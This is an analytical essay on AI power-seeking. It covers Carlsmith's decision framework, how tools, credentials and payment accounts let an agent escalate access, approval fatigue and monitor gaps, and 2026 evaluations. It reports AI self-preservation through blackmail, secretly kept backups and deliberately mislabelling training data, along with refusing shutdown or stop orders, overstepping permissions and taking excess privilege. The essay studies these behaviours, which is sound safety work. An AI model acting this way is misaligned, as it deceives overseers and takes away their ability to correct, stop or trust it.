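In his 2021 report, Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to hiring a contractor called Bob. Bob and Carlsmith each want money for themselves, but this need not be a problem. Carlsmith pays Bob for the work, doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and relies on the law and social pressure to discourage theft. If Bob had the account details, he could steal the money, even though he hadn't changed as a person. He might also be a better hacker than Carlsmith realises, in which case he can already steal it and Carlsmith doesn't know.

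The argument that real-world access raises the risk extends this to AI agents:

1. An agent that meets the conditions on agency and motivation will tend to seek power if its best plan for doing so is worth more to it than its best well-behaved plan.
2. The plans open to it depend on its abilities, its surroundings and what it knows about both. Real-world access is part of its surroundings.
3. Access can raise p. An agent that wants to copy itself to an outside server has no chance if it cannot reach the server, and some chance if it can.
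4. Access can raise A. Stolen money is worth more to an agent that can rent computers or pay people with it.
5. Access can lower I by opening less objectionable routes. An agent with a strong aversion to hacking might be willing to ask somebody to lend it an account.
6. Together or separately, these changes can lift the left side of the rule above S. An agent that used to behave well would then start to seek power, with the same motivations as before.

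The changes reinforce one another, because the agent gets the prize only if it succeeds. Raising A from 100 to 150 adds just 2.5 to the left side when p is 0.05, but 25 when p is 0.5. Several moderate changes together can therefore make seeking power worthwhile when one alone would not. Raising p to 0.35 alone leaves the left side at −4.5. If access also raises A to 150 and lowers I to 10, the left side is 16.5 and seeking power is worthwhile.

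Testing an agent under tight restrictions may therefore not show how it will behave when released with fewer. The agent in the example behaves well every time at p = 0.05, regardless of what it would do at p = 0.5. Carlsmith noted in 2021 that an agent may have more influence over the world after release than in training, and that a sophisticated agent might recognise the difference.

### How access can make good behaviour pay

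Access also raises S, because an agent that can look things up, run its own code and write to colleagues will get more done without breaking any rules. If S rises from 10 to 20 in the example, the agent goes back to behaving well at p = 0.5, because the left side is still only 15. Power-seeking would then be the agent's better option only if p were above about 0.54. Carlsmith lists improving the well-behaved option as one way to prevent power-seeking, and says there may also be moral reasons to do it.

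Access can also make detection more likely, since a company can record everything an agent does with an account it provides. Suppose the agent's dislike is 10 for a failure that nobody notices and 90 for one that people discover. If people discover half of its failures, F averages 50, as before. If better records raise that share to 90%, F rises to 82, and the left side at p = 0.5 drops from 15 to −1. In practice p would probably fall too, because a theft that the company discovers afterwards counts as a failure.

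The table sets out these cases, all with invented numbers.

| Case | p | A | I | F | S | Left side | Does seeking power pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little access | 0.05 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 10 | −43.5 | No |
| Access improves the odds | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| Access improves the odds, the prize and the route | 0.35 | 150 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 16.5 | Yes |
| Access improves the odds and honest work | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 15 | No |
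| Access improves the odds and detection | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 82 | 10 | −1 | No |

Whether more access makes power-seeking more attractive overall therefore depends on the kind of access and on what the agent wants. A searchable archive that logs every query would help a research agent with its work but would be of little use for theft. A payment account that nobody checks might make theft easier without helping much with the research.

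Developers could also try to raise F directly by making failure as unpleasant as possible for the agent. Carlsmith says they should be very careful about this, for both ethical and practical reasons, and he is extremely wary of using punishment as a safety tool for AI.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, doubts that people could keep a very capable system harmless by making good behaviour the system's best option. The commenter expects the system to respond with plans that look harmless but increase its advantage. In terms of the rule, the system would have found a way to seek power with a low I and a low F, and people would mistake it for honest work.

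This is a good reason not to assume that a cooperating agent is satisfied. A company that rewards an agent's good behaviour with more access could be giving it exactly what it was seeking. But the objection assumes that the agent has long-term aims and can fool the people watching it, so it is much weaker for an agent whose aims don't extend beyond a short task.

### When success is almost certain

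Much of the older writing on AI risk could skip most of this weighing because it was about a system that could hardly fail. Bostrom calls this position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough to let the system dominate the world completely. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger version, in which the system could take over very easily and in many ways.

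If p is close to 1, the term for failure almost disappears and the rule becomes A − I > S. If there are many routes to taking over, the system can probably find one that it doesn't much object to, so I shrinks too and the rule becomes A > S. The system then only needs to slightly prefer the results of taking over to the best it could do otherwise, and even a weak form of instrumental convergence makes that plausible.

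In Bostrom's example, an AI system told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to check and recheck that it has done so. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* treats the example's silliness as instructive, since the plan makes sense only if the system loses almost nothing by taking over. Similarly, Tarsney's theorems are most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

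Even here, the conclusion doesn't always follow. In another of Carlsmith's examples, you care about making one paperclip and spending the next week with your family. Taking over the world would make you very sure of getting the paperclip, but you would be away from home for a month. Even if the takeover was bound to succeed, you could easily prefer to stay with your family and be slightly less sure. In that case, S would be greater than A in the formula.

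Inhibitions could also hold the system back, depending on how thoroughly developers can instil them. The usual worry is that a system with a firm rule against lying will find a way to mislead people that it doesn't define as lying. Carlsmith thinks this may be manageable if developers can give a system a long list of inhibitions, including against manipulating people, hacking, and doing anything that people would object to at the time. He also points out that even if one plan is sure to succeed, there may be few others like it. If the only reliable plan involved killing people, a system strongly averse to killing might still refuse.

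Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", though not obvious, that the first superintelligent system would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI capabilities rose extremely fast. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, some of them working on security and monitoring in the same company, and rival companies would have powerful systems of their own. These other systems would keep p down only as long as they didn't join a takeover attempt. A group of AI systems that could easily coordinate to take over would be in much the same position as a single system with a decisive advantage.

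The access people choose to give a superintelligent system may not matter much, since Carlsmith's best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence could easily hack its way out of the strongest containment of early 2025. A very weak agent, by contrast, may have almost no chance of gaining power however many accounts it has. The access argument is most relevant to agents between these extremes, which could do a great deal with a connection or an account but couldn't reliably get one for themselves.

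### When the agent misjudges its chances

An agent decides based on its estimate of p, but the outcome depends on the true value. The 2024 version of Carlsmith's framework assumes that the two are reasonably close. Taylor's *Misguided power-seeking* (2026) argues that they may not be, and that AI systems could attempt hopeless plans that still do serious harm.

Taylor argues that models can acquire a tendency to seek power that has nothing to do with its usefulness, for example through reinforcement learning or persona selection. In persona selection, as *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes it, a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that character had a taste for power, it might seek power even when no larger plan required it. Carlsmith considers an intrinsic desire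 for power a real possibility, but he leaves it aside because it depends on specific claims about what systems learn in training, not on the general usefulness of power.

The other part concerns uneven abilities. A model may be excellent at tasks with a clear test of success, such as breaking into a computer, but poor at judging whether the break-in would advance a larger plan. It could then carry out each dangerous action competently as part of a plan with no plausible chance of working. Taylor thinks this makes the world vulnerable earlier than the usual argument implies, because the danger doesn't require a system that could succeed in gaining power.

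There is good evidence that AI agents overestimate their chances at ordinary tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that one Gemini-based agent, when asked after finishing its work, put its success rate at 77% when it was really 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work tended to give the best estimates, but even those were too optimistic. If the agent in the invented example believed p was 77% when it was really 22%, it would value seeking power at about 50 and go ahead, although the correct value is about −21.

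An agent considering a theft would need to estimate its chances of success beforehand, and Barkan and colleagues tested how well models do this. Every model overestimated its success on a set of 1,140 Python tasks. In the contract experiment, the models remained overconfident even after failing about half of the tasks they had accepted. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned by the fifth contract to accept only about half of them. Its profits rose mainly because it turned down more work, since it got no better at telling which tasks it could do.

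Experience didn't reliably help within a single long task either. Barkan and colleagues asked models to fix software problems using up to 70 tool calls each, and to estimate their chances of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along. An agent like that would be unlikely to notice midway that its plan was hopeless and give up.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones are also overconfident. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) compares models on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer. The least overconfident, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success by 38 and 41 points. Even a 13-point error could change an agent's decision. In the invented example, an agent with a real chance of 0.40 should behave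 well, but if it believes the chance is 0.53, it will seek power.

Barkan and colleagues think this lack of self-knowledge limits the current risk from several kinds of misalignment. An agent that cannot tell when it will fail makes bad decisions about high-stakes actions, such as attempting a cyberattack that fails and can lead to its detection. They add that the estimates could improve quickly in future models. Taylor focuses on the damage an agent does before its plan fails. Both can be right, because overconfidence would make a successful takeover less likely but harmful attempts more common.

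The experiments used authorised coding tasks, most of them far shorter than any plan for gaining power would be, so they don't show that models misjudge such plans in the same way. A model with strong enough inhibitions would also refuse to pursue one, however good it thought its chances were.

If Taylor is right, though, access matters even when p stays close to zero. An agent with no hope of taking over a company could still wipe its servers if it had an administrator's password. The threat of detection would do less to deter an overconfident agent, because it doesn't expect to be caught. Taylor therefore wants more attention to option control, which here means limiting what systems can do, because such limits work even when the agent has misjudged the odds.

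## What access consists of, and why it is handed over

An administrator's password is one form of real-world access. Other forms, such as the ability to read web pages, seem much less dangerous, but an agent with several of them can do things that no single one would allow.

### Kinds of access

The most basic distinction is between reading and acting. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) separates perception tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, fall between the two.

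An agent that can read the internet can look up information that was missing from its training data. Reading doesn't change anything outside the agent, but it can affect what the agent does next, because strangers can plant instructions in a web page and the agent may follow them. This attack is known as prompt injection.

Writing to the internet lets an agent send messages, fill in forms and edit pages that other people rely on. An ordinary browser can both read and write, so an agent that has one is hard to limit to reading. Running code allows an even wider range of actions, though code in a sandbox with no outside connection can affect only what is in the sandbox, while code on a company's network can affect whatever the network lets it reach.

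Accounts and credentials, such as passwords and access keys, give the agent rights on other computers. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive files through a tool made for the purpose, through a browser if it has the user's login details, or through code if it has the right key. Removing the tool would leave the other two routes open.

With a payment account, an agent can buy goods, rent computers and hire people. Financial regulators worry particularly about cryptocurrency, because its payments are harder to reverse and get less oversight. An agent that directs other AI systems can do more work at once, and may be able to use their tools when it lacks its own. An agent that controls drones, laboratory robots or factory equipment can affect the physical world without a person to carry out its instructions. Carlsmith expects automated infrastructure to be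 much easier for a power-seeking system to control than infrastructure that depends on human workers.

A system needs no special tool to influence people who act on its advice. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that even a sandboxed system can affect the world through the people who operate it. An internet connection greatly widens its influence. They warn that a system shouldn't be considered tightly restricted just because it can act only online, since the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. People who deal with an agent also may not know that it is an AI. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that most don't disclose this by default.

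Bengio and colleagues treat affordances as part of what makes a system an agent, along with intelligence and the pursuit of goals. They compare a system without affordances to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act. On this view, connecting a system to the internet makes it more of an agent, even if nothing inside it changes. It would not, however, make the system more of an APS system. In Stein's account, the model determines how strongly an agent tends to misbehave, and its tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful actions. An agent without action tools can still deceive its user.

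### How one kind leads to another

An agent may be able to use the access it has to get more. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, define three sets of capabilities that help to describe this:

- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do if it had whatever affordances it needed.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has.
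- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with any further affordances it could get from its present position.

For example, a language model that can't add two six-digit numbers may still get the answer if it has a browser, because it can find a calculator online.

A system's reachable capabilities depend on its own abilities as well as on what people give it. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only link to the outside is a terminal through which researchers communicate with it. A weak system could do little with this, but a sufficiently capable one might manipulate the researchers into connecting it to the internet. A list of a very capable agent's tools and accounts can therefore badly understate what the agent could do.

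Access might build up if, for example, a company gives an agent an account on a freelancing website and the agent starts using it for its own purposes.

1. **The account brings in money.** The agent sells its work and keeps the payments. The website could stop this by checking who is behind the account, and the company could stop it by reviewing what the agent does there. Carlsmith mentions a laboratory that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, as an example of an easy correction. Even if nobody notices, the agent has to compete with other sellers.
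2. **The money buys computing power.** The agent rents computers in a data centre. The rental company could ask for proof of identity, or a bank could block the payment. The computers may also be expensive, because many other businesses want them.
3. **The computing power runs more copies.** The agent needs a copy of the model it runs on, which the developer may keep on secure servers. It could instead pay to use the model as a customer would, but the developer could then notice the unusual use and cut it off.

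The copies could then earn more money and pay for further copies, although a larger operation would also be easier to notice.

Suppose each of the three steps has an independent 50% chance of succeeding. The agent then has a one in eight chance of getting its copies. If the company gives it a well-funded payment account, the agent can skip the first step, and its chance rises to one in four. If the company also puts it in charge of rented computers, its chance rises to one in two. In practice, the steps are unlikely to be independent, because a company that doesn't check one account may not check the others. An agent whose attempt fails unnoticed can also try again.

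Sharkey and colleagues suggest that an advanced agent should need human permission for actions such as using money, running code or creating new copies of itself.

### Gradual and unintentional deployment

Carlsmith uses "deployment" to mean the point at which a system leaves development and testing and gains real-world influence, even if only through people who follow its instructions. He treats this as a single moment for simplicity, but notes that it is sometimes a continuing process in which many separate decisions each give the system somewhat more influence. OpenAI, for example, first let some people use GPT-3 and then offered limited access through a service it still controlled.

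Users grant some access because the agent asks for it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped work of its own accord, it did so to request missing credentials or other access in 12% of cases. Such a request may be reasonable for the task, but a user who agrees to it is probably thinking about that task and not about everything the agent can now reach.

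*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving agents autonomy gradually, relaxing the need for human approval as they show they are reliable. This makes sense if the main danger is honest mistakes, but less sense if an agent might be behaving well in order to gain access.

A system can also gain influence before anyone decides to release it. Carlsmith calls this "unintentional deployment" and gives the example of a system that breaks out of its training environment. Other things being equal, he would rather see problems before release than after, because developers have more control at that stage and the system can do less harm, but an escape removes much of that advantage.

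Sharkey and colleagues point out, however, that some systems learn by interacting with real people or websites, so they can affect the world during training without escaping. Thieves might also steal a model and run it without the developer's restrictions. More capable models are more attractive to thieves and may be better at copying themselves to outside computers. Tight limits on access may therefore be hardest to enforce on the systems that most need them.

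### Why people grant access

The simplest reason to grant access is that agents are more useful when they can act. If an agent can only suggest a repair to a website, a person still has to make it. With the right account, the agent can make the repair and test it.

Carlsmith illustrates how hard this usefulness could be to resist by imagining chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than humans. The chimps live in a laboratory and work in return for food and entertainment, but would seize power if it got them more of either. They can design vaccines, cure cancer and plan winning election campaigns. Carlsmith expects that people would find it harder and harder to avoid giving the chimps influence outside the laboratory, even knowing the risk. A politician who refused their help might lose to one who accepted it.

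Companies also have strong reasons to avoid selling dangerous products. Few people would buy a cleaning robot that killed their cats, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly. He is therefore less worried about agents that obviously misbehave than about those that do excellent work in testing but would seek power in some situation the tests didn't cover.

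Competition could weaken this caution. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that AI systems won't need to plot for influence if people hand it to them. Human checks on an AI system's decisions are expensive, and a company that keeps them may lose out to one that doesn't. Governments and armed forces face the same pressure. Bengio and colleagues (2025) add that competition favours systems that are more autonomous as well as more capable.

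Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change, because a company can profit from taking a risk while everyone else bears much of the possible harm. But he notes that drug companies compete to be first without necessarily driving safety standards down, perhaps because of regulation, legal liability and market forces. Competition might therefore lower standards, but how far they fall depends on the rules and the market.

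Supervision also takes time and effort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how an agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe. The agent produces plans and results faster than the user can review them. After many requests for approval, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who rely on agents for a long time also lose the skills they need to supervise them. They connect this with an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

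There is now experimental evidence of approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to take an action. This could just mean that nearly all the requests are harmless, so Anthropic arranged an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but that doesn't explain why the rejection rate was lower later in a session.

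Anthropic has responded by giving much of the checking to another AI system, which reviews each action in "auto mode" and blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

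Auto mode is also commercially attractive. Anthropic says business customers who use it produce about 25% more code changes, though those who chose it may have been more productive anyway.

### How much access agents have in 2026

The best evidence on agents' tools comes from Stein's study of 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Developers publish these tools in small programs called servers, which connect agents to outside services through a widely used standard, the Model Context Protocol. Stein classified the tools with a language model and estimated their use from download counts. The table shows the main changes, along with a measure of how long Claude Code works without stopping.

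| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action tools as a share of tool downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% (February 2026) | Stein |
| General-purpose tools, such as browsers, as a share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% (February 2026) | Stein |
| Public servers that let agents make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 (February 2026) | Stein |
| New servers built with detectable help from AI | 6% (January 2025) | 62% (February 2026) | Stein |
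| Length of the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted runs | under 25 minutes (October 2025) | over 45 minutes (January 2026) | Anthropic |

The shift towards action came mainly from general-purpose tools that let agents operate a browser or a whole computer. These are harder to control than a tool that does one thing, because the same browser can download a necessary file or a harmful program. The number of payment servers rose about 34-fold, roughly in line with the 36-fold rise in all public tools over the same period.

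Downloads show that someone installed a server, not that an agent used it, and Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download figures. The study also leaves out companies' private tools. Most of the action tools support work of medium importance, such as managing computer systems. In high-stakes occupations, they tend to support the less critical tasks. Medical tools, for example, can process images but not authorise prescriptions. Finance is the main exception, with far more action tools than its high stakes would suggest.

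Agents have also spread widely. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with them. Their own index includes only agents that can make changes on a computer, and nearly all of the 30 it covers rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A flaw in one model could therefore affect many agents at once, each with its own accounts and tools. Outsiders often can't tell what protections exist, because developers had published nothing for 135 of the index's 240 entries on safety.

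Most agents still work under fairly close supervision. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed them no more than ten steps before a human stepped in. Claude Code's median run lasted only about 45 seconds, and the longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, although some may have been simulated.

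People give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience with it. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who have had 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This can work well for mistakes that people can undo, but an interruption may come too late if the agent has already sent an email or made a payment.

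In a separate analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Power-seeking in pursuit of an assigned task would mostly involve decisions about how to do it. A user could choose a harmless goal and not notice that the agent was gaining more access than it needed.

### Access inside AI companies

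The companies that build the most capable AI systems use them internally first, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company has a strong incentive to automate their work. Doing so could help it build better systems, which could speed up its research and extend its lead. Stix and colleagues expect companies may increasingly keep their best systems to themselves for this reason.

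A system that does AI research may need access that few customers would give it, such as access to the company's code and the computers that train its next model. Its safeguards may also differ from those on the public version. If it were misaligned, it could gather resources or influence its successors while appearing to do its job. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use their systems internally. Their argument is mainly about systems more advanced than those of early 2025.

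Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People naturally supervise a system less as its work improves. Better results mainly show that the system has become more capable, but people could easily take them as evidence that it is also safe.

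Auto mode is now also the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic, which has described some of the actions auto mode blocked. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down programs across a large computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. In another case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Both could easily have been mistakes rather than attempts to gain power. But Claude came close to ending those training jobs only because it already had access to the computers running them.

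## What tests of current models have found

An AI agent that deletes a file or refuses to stop may be seeking power, or it may be confused, careless or doing what it thinks its user wants. An experiment is good evidence of power-seeking only if the system took or kept power that its task didn't require or that nobody had authorised, and did so because the power was useful for something. The researchers must also rule out their own instructions as the cause.

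Early experiments met only some of these conditions. OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek agents took control of blocks and ramps for a clear purpose, but nobody had forbidden it. The 2023 MACHIAVELLI benchmark measured how agents trade off reward against ethical behaviour in text-based games, where any power they gain is fictional. Newer tests place language models in sandboxes with real software or in detailed simulations of an office.

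### An AI system administrator

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put language models in charge of a sandboxed Linux computer. Borrowing from MACHIAVELLI, they define power-seeking as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned task requires. They hold each model to the principle of least privilege, under which an administrator uses only the access a job needs.

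If a model is asked to create an account that can only read log files and also gives itself unlimited administrator rights, it has sought power. Using extra rights doesn't count if the task requires them. The researchers looked for self-preservation, increased autonomy, acquisition of resources, unauthorised changes to the system, and concealment.

Each run consisted of ten tasks in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per task, and the model wrote down its reasoning beside every command. The researchers compared four conditions: warning the model that it would face termination if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, telling it that they would review its work for shortcuts, giving it both messages, and giving it neither. Each of the seven models did ten runs per condition, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

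Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, judged the transcripts and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%, as power-seeking. Human reviewers rejected 11 of these, leaving 40. In a separate check, the researchers told a model to acquire privileges and persist, and the judge flagged every run, so it can at least detect blatant cases. The table gives the rates corrected for the judge's errors. The last two columns show the judge's average scores, from 0 to 1, for behaviour that Azarm and colleagues count separately.

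| Model | Tasks with power-seeking | Reward hacking score | Refusal-to-stop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.084 | 0.340 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.022 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.027 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.018 | 0.295 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0.005 | 0 |

Each model attempted 400 tasks, so a rate of 1% means about four tasks. With the warning of termination alone, the judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks, compared with 14 in the baseline and 15 in each of the other two conditions. The warning would be expected to increase power-seeking, because it leaves a model less to gain from honest work when the tests are going badly, but these numbers are too small to conclude much about the effect of a threat.

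Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for nearly half of the flagged tasks, and Azarm and colleagues attribute much of its behaviour to hallucination. The model could see the names of upcoming tasks, and after finishing one it sometimes made up the details of another and started work. In one run it repaired a data pipeline as asked, then invented an assignment to analyse log files. Nobody had authorised this, but it gave the model no lasting power, and nothing in the model's reasoning suggests that it was seeking any.

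Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to what the theory predicts. Under threat of termination, it checked its pass rate and, if the rate was below 70%, went back to fix tasks it had failed. It wrote openly that it wanted to get above that threshold. This is self-preservation, but Opus pursued it by doing more of its assigned work properly, and it never hid anything or raised its own privileges.

The more worrying results are not counted in the power-seeking score. During some tasks, the researchers sent a security alert ordering the model to abandon its work. The alert included a code mentioned in the model's original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, reasoning that somebody had stolen the code and was impersonating the operator. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a signed message, although no system for signing messages existed. Grok 4 interpreted the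 alerts as attempts to trick it into breaking its safety rules.

These refusals could arguably be left out of the score, since the models' stated reasons concerned fraud, not survival. The alert also reached Claude as an ordinary user message, because the researchers had no other way to send one mid-conversation. But if the emergency were real, the operator would still have an agent that refused to stop.

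The evidence for the low rates has other limits. Azarm and colleagues tuned the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where this is standard practice, so a stricter rule would flag more cases. They checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed as harmless, and assumed the rest were harmless. All runs used the same tasks in the same order. The researchers also think that power-seeking may emerge only after days or weeks of work. Because the models had broad rights on the computer from the start, they had less to gain from seeking more than an agent that begins with almost none.

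### Taking more access than the task needs

Excess access is easier to measure when an agent has to choose between tools. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models six tools in each of 544 simulated scenarios. Any of the six could do the job, but three had more privilege than the job required. For example, to answer a question about a calendar, an agent might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that opens a whole workspace, including emails and files.

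Six of the models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models did this more often when the researchers made the weaker tools return temporary errors unrelated to privilege, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to a powerful tool in 13 scenarios after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two.

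The simplest explanation is that the agent is trying to finish the job, and a broader tool seems more likely to work. The agent keeps nothing afterwards, so this is very different from a plan to gain power. But an agent with several kinds of access may use the widest one when a narrow one would do, which makes any mistake more harmful.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents respect permissions that are stated in instructions but not technically enforced. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped, and in each task the agent could take either an authorised or an unauthorised route. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent is able to post from the user's account but doesn't have permission to. In one run, it posted sensitive code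 on the forum before reporting the correct fix.

Agents took unauthorized actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models from 2026. Giving them more time to reason made almost no difference. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures in the task led to unauthorized actions in 23.5% of runs, compared with 17.6% for planted malicious instructions.

Zhang and colleagues go too far in saying that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. Every task was derived from a case in which an agent had already gone wrong, and everyday requests are presumably easier. Most of the overstepping also has little to do with power. For example, an agent that posts on a forum without permission breaks the user's trust but is no better placed to do anything else. The runs lasted at most five minutes, which left little time for an agent to gain power and then use it.

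### Resisting shutdown

Power-seeking and disobedience are harder to tell apart when the order is to shut down. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer more problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

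Instructions greatly changed how often models resisted shutdown. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% once the researchers told it that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others. A team at Google DeepMind then explained to three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system was going to replace them, and that they would be wiped.

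A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more after hearing that, but these models resisted less. Instrumental convergence could still explain the original results, because it requires only a goal that shutdown would interrupt, and the models had maths problems to solve. But the results fit equally well with a more mundane explanation, that the models had two conflicting instructions and followed the one that looked like the real assignment. Clear instructions removed that conflict and nearly all of the resistance, which favours the more mundane explanation.

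Thorstad adds that this is a single study of one harmless task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. He accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but he doesn't think it follows that they would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

In Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic has since reported that newer Claude models behave much better in this scenario, so *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested for different failures.

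One simulation by Lynch and colleagues comes close to meeting all the conditions for power-seeking. An agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro had been told to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began to do so, the agent copied its memory files to a public blog and asked readers to make further copies. Told to remove the backup, it took down the visible request but secretly stored another copy, writing that it would be "proactive about my own continuity". The files held the agent's memory, not the model itself, so it had not fully replicated, but it had kept a copy against orders and written down why. The researchers don't give a rate for this behaviour, and they found it by searching for scenarios in which models misbehave.

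### Whether models act for a purpose

A model's stated reasons for an action may not be accurate, so a better way to look for a purpose is to change what the action would achieve and see whether the model still does it. Lynch and colleagues did this by asking models to label 18 transcripts in which another AI system had refused an order on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". Some prompts said developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to make such refusals. Others said developers would train against the transcripts labelled "compliant".

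Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when the right one would have discouraged refusals, but only 16.7% of the time when the consequence was reversed. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4% and 3.3%. The transcripts were identical, so the difference must come from what the models expected to happen to the labels. In some of their reasoning, the models mention protecting future versions of themselves, which is similar to Bostrom's point that agents have reasons to keep their present goals. Much of the reasoning is about whether future models would help with things like mass surveillance.

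The behaviour was also easy to reduce. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, largely because the model declined to give a label. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, but the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to care about.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute looked for purposeful behavior on a much larger scale in *Propensity Inference*. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, where a model could, for instance, suppress a message that recommended discontinuing it. They varied 12 features of each scenario independently. Six, such as a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it, should matter to an agent pursuing a strategy. The other six included the date and instructions to act independently.

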